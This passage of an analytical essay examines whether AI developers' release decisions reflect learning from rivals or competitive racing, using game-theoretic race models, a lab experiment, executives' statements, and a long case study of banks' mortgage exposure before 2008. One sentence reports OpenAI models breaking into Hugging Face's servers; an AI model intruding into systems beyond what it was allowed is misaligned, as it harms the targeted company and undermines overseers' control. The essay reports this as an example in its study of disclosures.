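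In the release example, verification matters because rivals may doubt that a warning is sincere. Suppose they think there is a one in four chance that the company would have issued its warning whatever its tests had found. Then even perfect evidence, which always appears at unsafe levels and never at safe ones, has a ratio of only 4 for them. The ratio can't exceed one divided by the probability that the warning is insincere. To get above 12 and stop every launch, a company must persuade its rivals that this probability is below about 8 percent. To get above 36 and influence a naive developer that has seen five launches, the probability must be below 3 percent. The threshold of 4/3 is much easier to reach. Evidence with a ratio of 12, such as a finding that appears at 60 percent of unsafe levels and 5 percent of safe ones, still exceeds it unless rivals think the warning is more likely than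 not to be insincere.

Rivals and critics have questioned AI companies' warnings in this way. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026 and warned about the model's hacking abilities, Sam Altman, head of its competitor OpenAI, accused it of using fear as marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has argued that Anthropic wants regulation to sideline competitors. It also reports that Anthropic proposed that AI companies suspend frontier development together, on condition that no competitor uses the pause to get ahead. That condition resembles the hysteresis trap, since each company can believe the warnings and still wait for the others.

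Many of the warnings are probably sincere. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that many experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who sees a conflict of interest in the companies' calls for safety rules, told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the views were "very genuinely held" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). But a company that sincerely believes AI is dangerous can still exaggerate what a particular test found, and rivals deciding whether to launch need to know the real result.

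### Which disclosures carry the most weight

A verified incident is probably the strongest kind of disclosure. If a serious incident would follow within a year at 65 percent of unsafe levels and 5 percent of safe ones, its likelihood ratio is 13, which would make even a developer with a passed test hold back. But an incident may reflect one developer's poor safeguards instead of the danger of the capability, and rivals will be inclined to think so. Who reports the incident also matters. After OpenAI reported that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the Cornell researcher John Thickstun, in the Hindustan Times article *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, called the account primarily a public relations story. Confirmation by the victim or an outside investigator would make that reading less plausible.

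An independent test result is usually weaker, but rivals can check it more easily. One published fail with a ratio of 3 makes developers act on their own tests, and three independent fails stop every launch. Three fails on the same evaluation suite may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Rivals that can run the test on their own models come closest to the condition in the early-warning model, because they do not have to trust whoever published the result.

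A rival that holds back a release loses sales, so a hold is harder to fake than a public statement. A hold during a run of launches may be especially informative, because a developer that takes its rivals' launches into account would need private evidence with a ratio above 4 to hold at that point. The first developer in line would hold after an ordinary failed test. Without an explanation, however, rivals cannot tell whether safety was the reason, and Altman's reaction to Mythos shows that competitors can see even an explained hold as marketing. The explanation helps most if it describes the failed test in enough detail for rivals to repeat it.

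Employees who resign to warn the public often give up a lot of money. Astral Codex Ten mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Jacob Coxon, who probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in 2026. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence about whether any one release is safe. Colleagues who saw the same test results stayed, and a company with thousands of employees might well lose a few worried ones even if its next model were safe. A general warning may therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A specific failed test that rivals can rerun is much more useful, since a ratio of 3 is already enough to make them act on their own results.

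## Learning from rivals, competing with them, or both

In the release example, a developer whose model has just failed its test is left with 4:3 odds that the model is safe. A good launch gains 1 and a bad one loses 9, so launching has an expected loss of about 3.3 and the developer should hold off. Rivals' launches can change that decision in three ways.

Rivals' launches can lower the developer's estimate of the risk. Two launches by rivals that acted on their own tests lift the odds to 12:1, and launching then has a small expected gain. An information cascade requires this kind of learning. Rivals' launches can also mean that the developer loses more by holding. If customers and investors would leave for a rival, and the developer counts that loss as more than 3.3, it should launch even though its odds are still 4:3. Finally, the developer's own release may add little harm once rivals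 have launched, because anyone who wants to misuse the capability can already buy it elsewhere. If a further release would add less than about 15 percent of the harm of the first, launching is worthwhile at 4:3. Some safety frameworks explicitly allow for this kind of marginal risk.

A rival's release changes a developer's beliefs about a capability's danger only if the developer treats the release as evidence. A developer that launches because of competitive pressure, or because its own release would add little risk, may still be quite sure that the capability is dangerous.

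Developers may also launch within weeks of one another without following each other's releases. Those that use similar methods and computing power may reach the same capability at about the same time and run similar tests. In the release example, two developers with independent tests both get a false pass at 1 in 16 unsafe levels. If they run the same test, both get a false pass at 1 in 4. Two mistaken launches are then four times as common, although neither developer paid attention to the other.

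### Races in which nobody learns about the danger

Several theorists have modelled AI races in which the competitors already know how the risk works. These competitors cannot learn about the risk from each other, so any imitation comes from competition.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

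Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the cost:

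se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 removes the risk.

Information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's, because the leader cuts corners when it can see a rival close behind. After a real launch, rivals can measure the model's abilities and infer something about the developer's tests. The measurements are much more precise than the inferences, so a launch may increase the pressure on rivals more than it improves their knowledge of the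 risk.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. With more firms in the race, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. By the same logic, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, likewise finds that the race stops only if the competitors bear the cost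 of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability that would take.

### How far competition can push

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far two firms will advance a dangerous technology before each stops for good. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits. The rate at which it might strike depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. A firm keeps going as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster that progress brings.

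If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would go, and no further than the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival would stand still. A firm that stops at that upper limit knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. For one set of values the paper plots, the monopolist stops at a technology level of about 1.9 and the upper limit is about 3.5, where the disaster rate is nearly twice as high.

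The upper limit fails if firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while the risk continues, so each would rather stop second. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes self-sustaining, and a disaster is then certain. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a race on that scale brings disaster after one unit of time on average, but it becomes self-sustaining only if a stop goes unnoticed for more than 15 units on average. Detection would therefore have to be very slow to cause this on its own. If detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the limit by roughly the average delay.

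Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may never stop, and takes two units of time on average to notice that the other has stopped. With the same illustrative numbers, both firms race until disaster if each sees less than about a 9 percent chance that the other would ever stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race forever. If each puts the chance at 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop race forever at most 4 percent of the time. Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

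In this model the danger comes from developing the technology, whether or not anyone uses it, so the model applies more directly to decisions to build the next AI system than to decisions to release a finished one. Firms in the model can also copy one another's restraint without learning anything, since a firm stops when its rival stops even though both already knew the risk.

### A model with both motives

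*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release decision more directly. Two firms each choose whether to deploy an AI system now or test it privately for one period and then decide. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe one imposes a liability on its owner, who then withdraws it. Firms that deploy together split the profits and losses. A firm that deploys alone keeps more than half of the market if the other enters later.

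Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, and that they are either both safe or both unsafe. The liability is 5, private tests are perfect, both periods count equally, and a firm that moves first keeps 70 percent of the market. Deploying now loses 0.2 on average, because the expected profit is 0.8 and the expected liability is 1. If the systems are safe, the firm also wins an extra 20 percent of the market next period, which is worth 0.16 on average. If the rival waits, this gain does not cover the loss, so the firm waits too. If the rival deploys, the two firms share the loss, which falls to 0.1 each. The gain now covers it, so the firm deploys.

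Each firm therefore deploys if it expects the other to, and together they end up 0.2 worse off than if both had waited. Choi and his co-authors call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Neither firm takes the other's launch as evidence of safety, so the race is not an information cascade, though an outsider might easily mistake it for one.

Sharing the loss builds marginal risk into the model, because the second launch adds nothing to total expected harm in the first period. This assumption makes sense if harm grows with market share, but less so if one person misusing either system could cause a catastrophe, since a second system with different weaknesses gives that person another one to exploit.

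Learning from a rival's decision to launch speeds up releases, but in the model, learning from the outcome of that launch can slow them down. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, so when private tests are poor, a firm may wait to see how its rival's release turns out. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both firms may wait even though they would do better to deploy together.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players could learn nothing about the danger from each other, because each player's risk of a setback depended only on their own unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Yet an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round by roughly 80 to 90 percent, in regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players did not choose safe significantly more often when the cap was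 90 percent than when it was 60. The effect of opponents' choices needs replication, because it emerged only in exploratory analysis after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses.

### What executives say about their motives

Executives' public statements fit the race models fairly well. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange because the firms in their model want to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

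An executive who took rivals' launches as proof of safety would have little reason to want everyone to pause. Amodei returned to the subject in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down on its own, which is what one would expect if companies maintain their pace more from fear of falling behind than from confidence in safety.

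Other motives could also explain these statements. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, so calling for it isn't necessarily public-minded restraint. An executive also gives up nothing by promising to stop on a condition that nobody expects to be met. Blaming competitors is more comfortable than admitting to having discounted a failed test.

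The statements are about the pace of the whole industry, while learning from rivals would affect decisions about particular models. An executive could sincerely want a general pause and still feel reassured about his own company's model when a rival launches one. He might not notice the effect, since repeated launches can make a capability seem ordinary without anyone consciously revising their estimate of its risk.

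### How competition weakens the lesson

If developers launch because of competitive pressure, their launches are weaker evidence of safety. Suppose half of the developers in the release example launch regardless of their test results, and nobody knows which ones. The probability that a developer launches is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 87.5 percent at a safe level and 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 62.5 percent at an unsafe one. A launch has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, compared with 3 when everyone follows their tests. If a share c of developers launch regardless, the ratio is (3 + c)/(1 + 3c).

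| Share of developers that launch regardless | Likelihood ratio of a launch | Launches in a row before others ignore a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 2.4 | 3 |
| 25 percent | 1.9 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 6 |
| 75 percent | 1.15 | 14 |
| 90 percent | 1.05 | 37 |

A developer that knows half the industry will launch regardless of the evidence is much harder to draw into an information cascade. It would have to see six launches in a row before joining one, which may be more than the number of rivals that reach a new capability level before it. But the public is no safer, because the first developer to reach an unsafe level now launches 62.5 percent of the time, up from 25 percent, without copying anyone.

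The danger is greater if developers don't discount their rivals' launches. After two launches, a developer that doesn't discount them puts the odds at 36:1, when they should be about 8:1. If it then fails its own test, it will still launch, believing the odds are 12:1 when they should be 2.6:1. This mistake is easy to make because a company knows its own commercial pressures in detail but sees only its rivals' finished products. Companies that believe what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos should already be discounting each other's launches.

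How much a developer discounts a rival's launch as evidence of acceptable risk should depend on whether the rival is ahead or behind. Players in the race experiment tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. If companies behave the same way, a launch by a developer with a comfortable lead is better evidence than a launch by one that is trying to catch up.

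Holds keep their full value as evidence because, in the example, only a developer that follows its test ever holds. A visible hold still has a ratio of 3 against safety and outweighs three launches. If the first developer in line holds, the developers that weigh the evidence hold too, while the others keep launching. The industry then looks split between cautious and bold companies, but from then on no developer's decision depends on its own test.

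### The most optimistic developer goes first

Launches can also mislead because of who makes them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgment, somebody takes the action more often than is best for the group, because one overly optimistic person is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

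In the release example, suppose five developers reach an unsafe level at the same time and each follows its own test. The chance that at least one gets a pass and launches is 1 − (3/4)^5, or 76 percent. With ten developers it is 94 percent. At a safe level, at least one almost always launches. News that one of the five has launched therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favor of safety.

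This is much less than the ratio of 3 for a launch by a developer chosen in advance. The difference matters because rivals usually notice a company because it launched first. If the rivals also know that the other four developers had equally capable models and held them back because of their tests, they have seen one pass and four fails. Together, these results count against safety by a factor of 27, and the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:27.

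The 2016 paper recommends a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. For AI releases, the effect of this principle depends on what developers conform to. A developer that defers to the judgment of four others that have held back is protected against its own false pass. But if several have already launched, deferring to their actions can prolong a mistaken cascade. Developers would do better to defer to what most of them would decide on their own evidence, which they can learn only by sharing test results.

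Critics doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many unilateral acts have turned out well. The release example has more lopsided stakes than most historical cases, since the harm from a bad launch is nine times the benefit of a good one. Developers disagree about whether real releases have such lopsided stakes.

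### How to tell the motives apart

A run of launches can't show whether learning, competition or low marginal risk explains it, but each explanation leads to different predictions about other events.

| Event | If the developer learns from rivals | If it is responding to competition | If it considers only marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival holds after a failed safety test | More likely to hold | Holds if it wanted to stop together, launches if it sees a chance to get ahead | More likely to hold |
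| A rival is delayed by a shortage of chips | No change | Same as above | More likely to hold |
| A company with different customers launches a similar model | More likely to launch | No change | More likely to launch, if the same people could misuse both |
| A rival's model causes an incident but stays on sale | More likely to hold | No change, or launches to win the rival's customers | No change |

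If nobody is following anybody, none of these events should make a difference.

A developer that holds a release after its rival does may be learning from the rival or responding to a change in competitive pressure. The race models show that competition can lead it either to hold or to go ahead. Comparing holds with different causes can help separate learning from competition. A chip shortage and a failed safety test can both delay a rival and relieve competitive pressure, but only the failed test provides information about safety. If developers slow down only after the failed test, they are probably learning from it.

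Learning is easier to distinguish from competition among companies with different customers, if such companies can be found. For example, a developer that sells only to one country's government has little commercial reason to match a consumer product. But developers also compete for investors, staff and prestige, so two companies with no customers in common may still be rivals.

The most direct evidence would be a developer's own risk estimates, written down before and after a rival's launch. If an estimate fell with no new test in between, the developer probably learned from the launch, while a developer under competitive pressure could launch with its estimate unchanged. But staff who know that managers want to launch may lower the estimate to suit them and cite the rival as a reason. One check is whether the estimate falls less after a launch by a company known to launch regardless of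 its test results, since a developer that was really learning from rivals would treat that launch as weaker evidence.

Experimenters can separate the motives by changing one at a time. In *Herding with and without payoff externalities*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007) started with a standard cascade game and then added different payoff effects, including an advantage for moving first and network effects, where the value of a choice depends on how many others make it. More than 6,000 people played over the internet, including 267 consultants from an international firm, according to the working-paper version.

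Researchers could adapt this design for AI companies by giving safety staff and managers the same test results and history of rival launches, but telling only half of them that the rivals were competing for their customers. Each participant would state the odds that a release was safe and then choose whether to launch. If the rivals' launches changed the stated odds, participants were learning from them. If the two groups stated the same odds but launched at different rates, competition caused the difference. The stakes would be tiny compared with those of a real release, but the study with consultants shows that researchers can recruit professionals for this kind of experiment.

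Outside the laboratory, a rival's bad news is the best test, because learning and competition then push companies toward opposite decisions. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) studied how drug companies reacted when a competitor's drug failed. The failure gives a company a reason to abandon a similar drug, which may fail too, but also a reason to continue, since it now has one fewer competitor. Krieger compared projects before and after such news with projects that the news did not affect, and found that learning outweighed competition. When the failed drug used the same technology and targeted the same market, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project.

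AI developers may respond less strongly to rivals' failures than drug companies do. A drug company that ignores a rival's failure will probably lose its own money on a drug that doesn't work, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI model falls on other people. Drug trials also produce clear failures that competitors hear about, whereas AI companies' failed safety tests usually stay private. The closest equivalent study in AI would test whether, after a publicised incident, developers whose models share the capability involved delayed their next releases by more than other developers did.

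## Banks and mortgage risk before 2008

The drug companies Krieger studied could learn from a competitor's failed trial because the result was clear and they heard about it. Banks that invested in American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis had no result that clear to learn from. Several of them built up very similar positions and lost tens of billions of dollars when house prices fell. Economists and investigators have offered several explanations, and not all of them involve banks learning from their rivals, though people often describe what happened as banks copying one another.

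### How the risk ended up with the banks

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to somebody with a poor credit record. Many subprime borrowers could keep up their payments only by refinancing, which was easy while house prices rose. In an interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which the US Congress set up to explain the crisis, Steve Eisman, a fund manager who bet against these loans, said the system worked as long as everyone could refinance. The interview appears in *The Madness*, the chapter on the last phase of the boom in the FCIC's 2011 report.

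Lenders sold most of these loans. In securitisation, a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, while those in the bottom tranche take the first losses in return for more interest. Banks then pooled the middle tranches of many such deals into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which they also divided into tranches. The top one, called the super-senior tranche, ranked above tranches that already had the highest credit rating, AAA, so bankers considered it almost free of risk.

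The supposed safety of a CDO's super-senior tranche depended on the CDO's mortgage securities not failing together. As a simplified example, suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage securities, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and the super-senior tranche loses money only if more than 40 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, in which case each security has an 80 percent chance of failing, and that each has about a 6 percent chance otherwise. Each security still fails 10 percent of the time on average, but the tranche now loses money about one time in 20.

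Bankers expected good loans in one region to make up for losses in another, according to the FCIC. Sihan Shu of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. noticed that every mortgage security already had about the same geographic mix, so combining a hundred of them added very little diversification.

Super-senior tranches paid so little interest that few outside investors wanted them. The insurer AIG took on much of the risk at first, but began to cut back in the spring of 2006, about when house prices peaked. The banks that arranged the deals, above all Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, then kept more of the tranches. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), its report on UBS, the CDO business worked towards the end only because these banks were willing to keep these tranches. UBS held $50 billion of them when the crisis began. It wrote down its assets by $42.8 billion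 between 2007 and mid-2008, and about half of that came from super-senior tranches.

### What UBS took from its rivals

In April 2008, UBS published a report to shareholders on its losses. According to a passage reproduced on the blog The Recapitulator (2008), UBS found in 2005 that it had fallen behind its competitors in fixed income (trading bonds and other debt) and then carried out a review with outside consultants. A consultant compared UBS's revenue in each product with the average of the top three firms and identified securities backed by subprime mortgages as a significant opportunity for growth, but didn't consider how much risk the bank could bear if it expanded into them.

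UBS learned from its rivals that the mortgage business was profitable, but not whether it was safe. Revenue earned while house prices were rising gave almost no information about how much banks would lose if prices fell. Months without incident after an AI release similarly give almost no information about the harm the model could cause if conditions changed.

UBS also did not follow its rivals when they became more cautious. Some of them had begun to reduce their securitisation business and their exposure to American housing by the third quarter of 2006, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. UBS's fixed-income managers saw signs that the housing market was weakening but remained convinced that their strategies carried little risk. In May 2007 they were still forecasting considerable growth, which would have required higher risk limits, and the bank added more super-senior tranches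 that quarter. If UBS had been in an information cascade, its rivals' retreat should have prompted it to re-examine its own evidence. Its managers behaved more like the players in Weizsäcker's experiments, who gave too little weight to what others did.

The evidence inside UBS was mixed. Its research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and their publications contained many signs that the market was deteriorating. But they did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so they gave no warning about the bank's largest holding. Internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could lose value much more suddenly than other AAA debt, but investigators found no evidence that anybody followed this up. The committee ordered a deeper analysis of the bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The evidence seems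 to have been lost within the bank before anyone had to weigh it against what competitors were doing.

The smaller firm ACA Management is a clearer example of drawing the wrong conclusion from another party's position. In 2007 it chose the securities for Abacus, a CDO that Goldman Sachs arranged. Laura Schwartz, who was responsible for the deal at ACA, told the FCIC she had believed that Paulson & Co. was buying the riskiest tranche and therefore wanted the deal to succeed. In fact Paulson was only betting against the deal, and had helped choose the securities. In 2010 Goldman paid a record fine and acknowledged that its marketing materials had been incomplete.

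Other investors could easily have made the same mistake. Earlier in the decade, they had treated a CDO manager's own investment in the riskiest tranche as a guarantee of quality. By the second half of 2006, hedge funds that also bet against other tranches were buying more than half of the riskiest tranches. Anyone who took those purchases as a sign of confidence was missing the funds' bets against the other tranches. Ira Wagner, head of the CDO group at the bank Bear Stearns, had turned down Paulson's proposal because he thought it encouraged the fund to pick the worst assets, but investors watching the market would not have seen a refusal like his.

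Regulators also deferred to the banks. American supervisors recognised as early as 2005 that CDOs could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing. Their late 2006 guidance on complex deals left out mortgage securities and CDOs because supervisors considered the risks of those products well understood.

### Pressure for returns

There is much more evidence that competition drove the banks. UBS had announced that it wanted to become a market leader in investment banking, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the pressure to catch up made mistakes more likely. According to Swissinfo, the bank's own report criticised its bonuses, which rewarded gross revenue without formally considering whether the earnings would last. CDO managers were under pressure too. One of them, Wing Chau, told the FCIC that fees on CDOs made from middling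 tranches had fallen by half, and managers could make up for this by creating more deals.

However, UBS's directors were cautious about risks they recognised. They wanted rapid growth and a conservative balance sheet, and the bank repeatedly rejected requests to take more risk in lending to heavily indebted companies. Super-senior tranches appeared to satisfy both aims. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its own high credit rating and earn a slightly higher rate on the tranches. The margin was so thin that this was worthwhile only on an enormous scale. The bank wanted to grow because of competition, and it grew in mortgages because the tranches were rated AAA.

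The best-known evidence for competitive pressure is a remark by Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, in a *Financial Times* interview of July 2007: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Prince was talking about loans for private equity buyouts, in which Citigroup was one of the biggest lenders, as the excerpt in Time shows, though people often quote the remark as an admission that the bank knew its mortgage business was dangerous. He expected the buyout boom to end at some point, but thought so much money was available that trouble in subprime mortgages would not disrupt it, according to the text quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Musical Chairs Theory of Markets* (2007).

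Prince saw the risk in buyouts and kept lending because the boom was still going, which fits the race models better than an information cascade. He apparently didn't see the risk in mortgages. In April 2010 he told a hearing that Citigroup's managers "did not foresee what lay before us", which Alex Evans quoted alongside the earlier statement on the blog Global Dashboard. Prince had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had also lost his job in November 2007 after $11 billion of new write-downs, according to CNNMoney.

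### One rating and many banks

Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely investors are to be repaid. Banks across the industry relied on these grades, so they shared any mistake in a rating. At UBS, risk managers relied so heavily on AAA ratings that their main measure of risk treated super-senior tranches as neutral, which kept the tranches out of key internal reports. According to the Swiss regulator, the agencies had not allowed for how sensitive CDOs were to defaults. Jamie Mai and Ben Hockett of Cornwall Capital, a small investment firm that bet against CDOs, told the FCIC that the ratings removed the need for buyers to do their own research.

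A shared rating, like a shared safety test, makes joint mistakes more common. If ten banks all relied on a single rating as accurate as the test in the release example, they would all approve a bad security one time in four. If each bank instead ran its own independent test of that accuracy, all ten would approve it about one time in a million.

Such agreement can arise without an information cascade, but it can still make rivals' purchases misleading. A bank that buys an AAA tranche and sees five competitors do the same may feel that five sets of experts have confirmed its judgement. If all five relied on the rating, their purchases added nothing to what the bank already knew. Eyster and his colleagues found the same double counting in their addition experiment.

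### Did the bankers believe it?

Bankers who sold mortgage securities while expecting a crash might have shown it in their own finances. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines the personal home purchases and sales of midlevel managers in the securitisation business between 2004 and 2006. The average manager neither timed the market nor bought cautiously, and some groups increased their exposure to housing particularly aggressively. This is good evidence that the people who put the deals together did not secretly expect a crash, but it does not cover the executives who decided how much risk their banks would take.

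Foote, Gerardi and Willen reach a similar conclusion about the market as a whole in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* They argue that borrowers and investors made sensible decisions given how optimistic they were about house prices, and they reject the popular story that these people were naive and deceived by industry insiders. They think financial innovation explains this optimism no better than it explains the Dutch tulip mania of the seventeenth century.

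The FCIC was harsher, writing that many people at every stage of the process understood that the mortgages would not perform as advertised. Both accounts could be right about different people. Someone who knew the loans were bad could sell them on, while by the commission's own account, the banks that kept the top tranches believed their models.

People in an information cascade can be sincerely optimistic. The third developer in the release example believes that launching is worthwhile, despite its own failed test. Similarly, a securitisation manager who had seen worrying loan files but was reassured by everyone else's confidence would still have bought a house. Home purchases show people's final beliefs, but not which evidence they set aside in forming them.

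### Expecting a joint rescue

Banks may also choose the same risks because they know governments are more likely to rescue them if they fail together. In *Too Many to Fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue that a regulator can sell one failed bank to a healthy competitor, but if many fail at once there are too few healthy buyers, and rescuing some of the failed banks becomes the least bad option. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, find a similar incentive in how banks fund themselves. When most banks rely on short-term borrowing, the authorities have to support all of them in a crisis, so a careful bank gives up profits for protection it didn't need.

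Suppose two banks each choose between two investments, and each investment has a 10 percent chance of ruining a bank that holds it. A bank's owners lose 10 if their bank fails alone, but only 6 if both banks fail and the government steps in. If the banks choose different investments that fail independently, each bank fails alone 9 percent of the time and both fail 1 percent of the time, so each bank's owners have an expected loss of 0.96. If the banks choose the same investment, any failure hits both, and the expected loss falls to 0.6. Each bank would therefore copy the other even if the shared investment earned up to 0.36 less. Neither learns anything about the risk from the other's choice, because both already know the odds.

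Governments rescued large banks, and CNNMoney notes that the US government ended up owning a third of Citigroup. But Citigroup's shares were stuck in the low single digits by the end, so the rescue gave shareholders little protection. There is little sign that managers at UBS were counting on a rescue. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that they felt relatively secure and believed the bank was well protected, and people rarely plan for help with a loss they think is nearly impossible. The expectation of a rescue may have mattered more to the lenders who funded the banks so cheaply, but the commission attributed UBS's good borrowing terms to its strong balance sheet and credit rating.

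### Who left early

Several firms pulled back from mortgage risk before the crash. One of the first was PIMCO, a large investment firm with one of the country's biggest CDO businesses. In early 2005 it announced that it would manage no new CDOs, partly because loan quality was getting worse. Scott Simon, a managing director, said at a conference that the rating agencies' methods were not strict enough for new kinds of loans with little track record.

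PIMCO's decision was close to an ideal warning because the firm gave up fees, acted publicly, and gave reasons that others could check. But Armand Pastine of Maxim Group, a rival CDO manager, told the same conference that pulling out of a profitable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". According to the FCIC, two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the other six fell to junk status. PIMCO had framed its decision partly as a matter of ethics and reputation, which made it easier for rivals to treat it as a difference in values instead of evidence about risk.

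AIG's retreat in 2006 should have been even more informative, since it had insured many of these deals. The banks responded by keeping the risk that AIG no longer wanted. Gary Gorton, the Yale economist who had designed AIG's model for assessing CDOs, told the commission that this "just seemed kind of odd".

Goldman Sachs quietly reversed its bet on mortgages. A US Senate investigation reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Goldman handled 30 to 40 percent of first-year trading in a new index of subprime risk. Most of the hedge funds it traded with wanted to bet against mortgages, which left Goldman holding the opposite position. By late 2006 its senior executives expected the market to get much worse. In December its mortgage department had a $6 billion bet that mortgage assets would rise in value, and by February 2007 it had a $10 billion bet that they would fall.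 Goldman made part of this change by selling its risk to investors through a new CDO. To buyers, the CDO looked like one more product from a leading bank, so Goldman's retreat may have encouraged others to take on mortgage risk.

### The index that made the risk public

Before 2006, it was hard for people who were pessimistic about subprime mortgages to profit from that view or to find out how many others shared it. The ABX index, which a group of securities firms launched in January 2006, tracked the cost of insuring selected subprime mortgage securities against default. As demand for this insurance rose, the index fell.

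Gorton argues in *The Panic of 2007* that the ABX index of subprime mortgage securities made scattered information public. Buyers had known less than sellers because the securities were so complex, and banks had spread the risk so widely that nobody could tell who held it. The index gave everyone a single price to watch and a way to bet against the market. This made the risk common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it and knew that others did too. The index also discouraged insincere warnings, because traders who exaggerated the danger to move the price would lose money if they were wrong.

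The index plunged in 2007, but UBS's CDO desk went on adding super-senior tranches. The bank's research analysts had been asking since the beginning of that year whether to value subprime securities with models or with the index. The index did not cover super-senior tranches directly, which made it easier to believe that bad news about ordinary mortgage securities didn't apply to them. Senior managers also had no figure for the bank's total subprime holdings. They saw only net positions, which left out anything the bank considered hedged, even when the hedge covered just the first 2 to 4 percent of losses.

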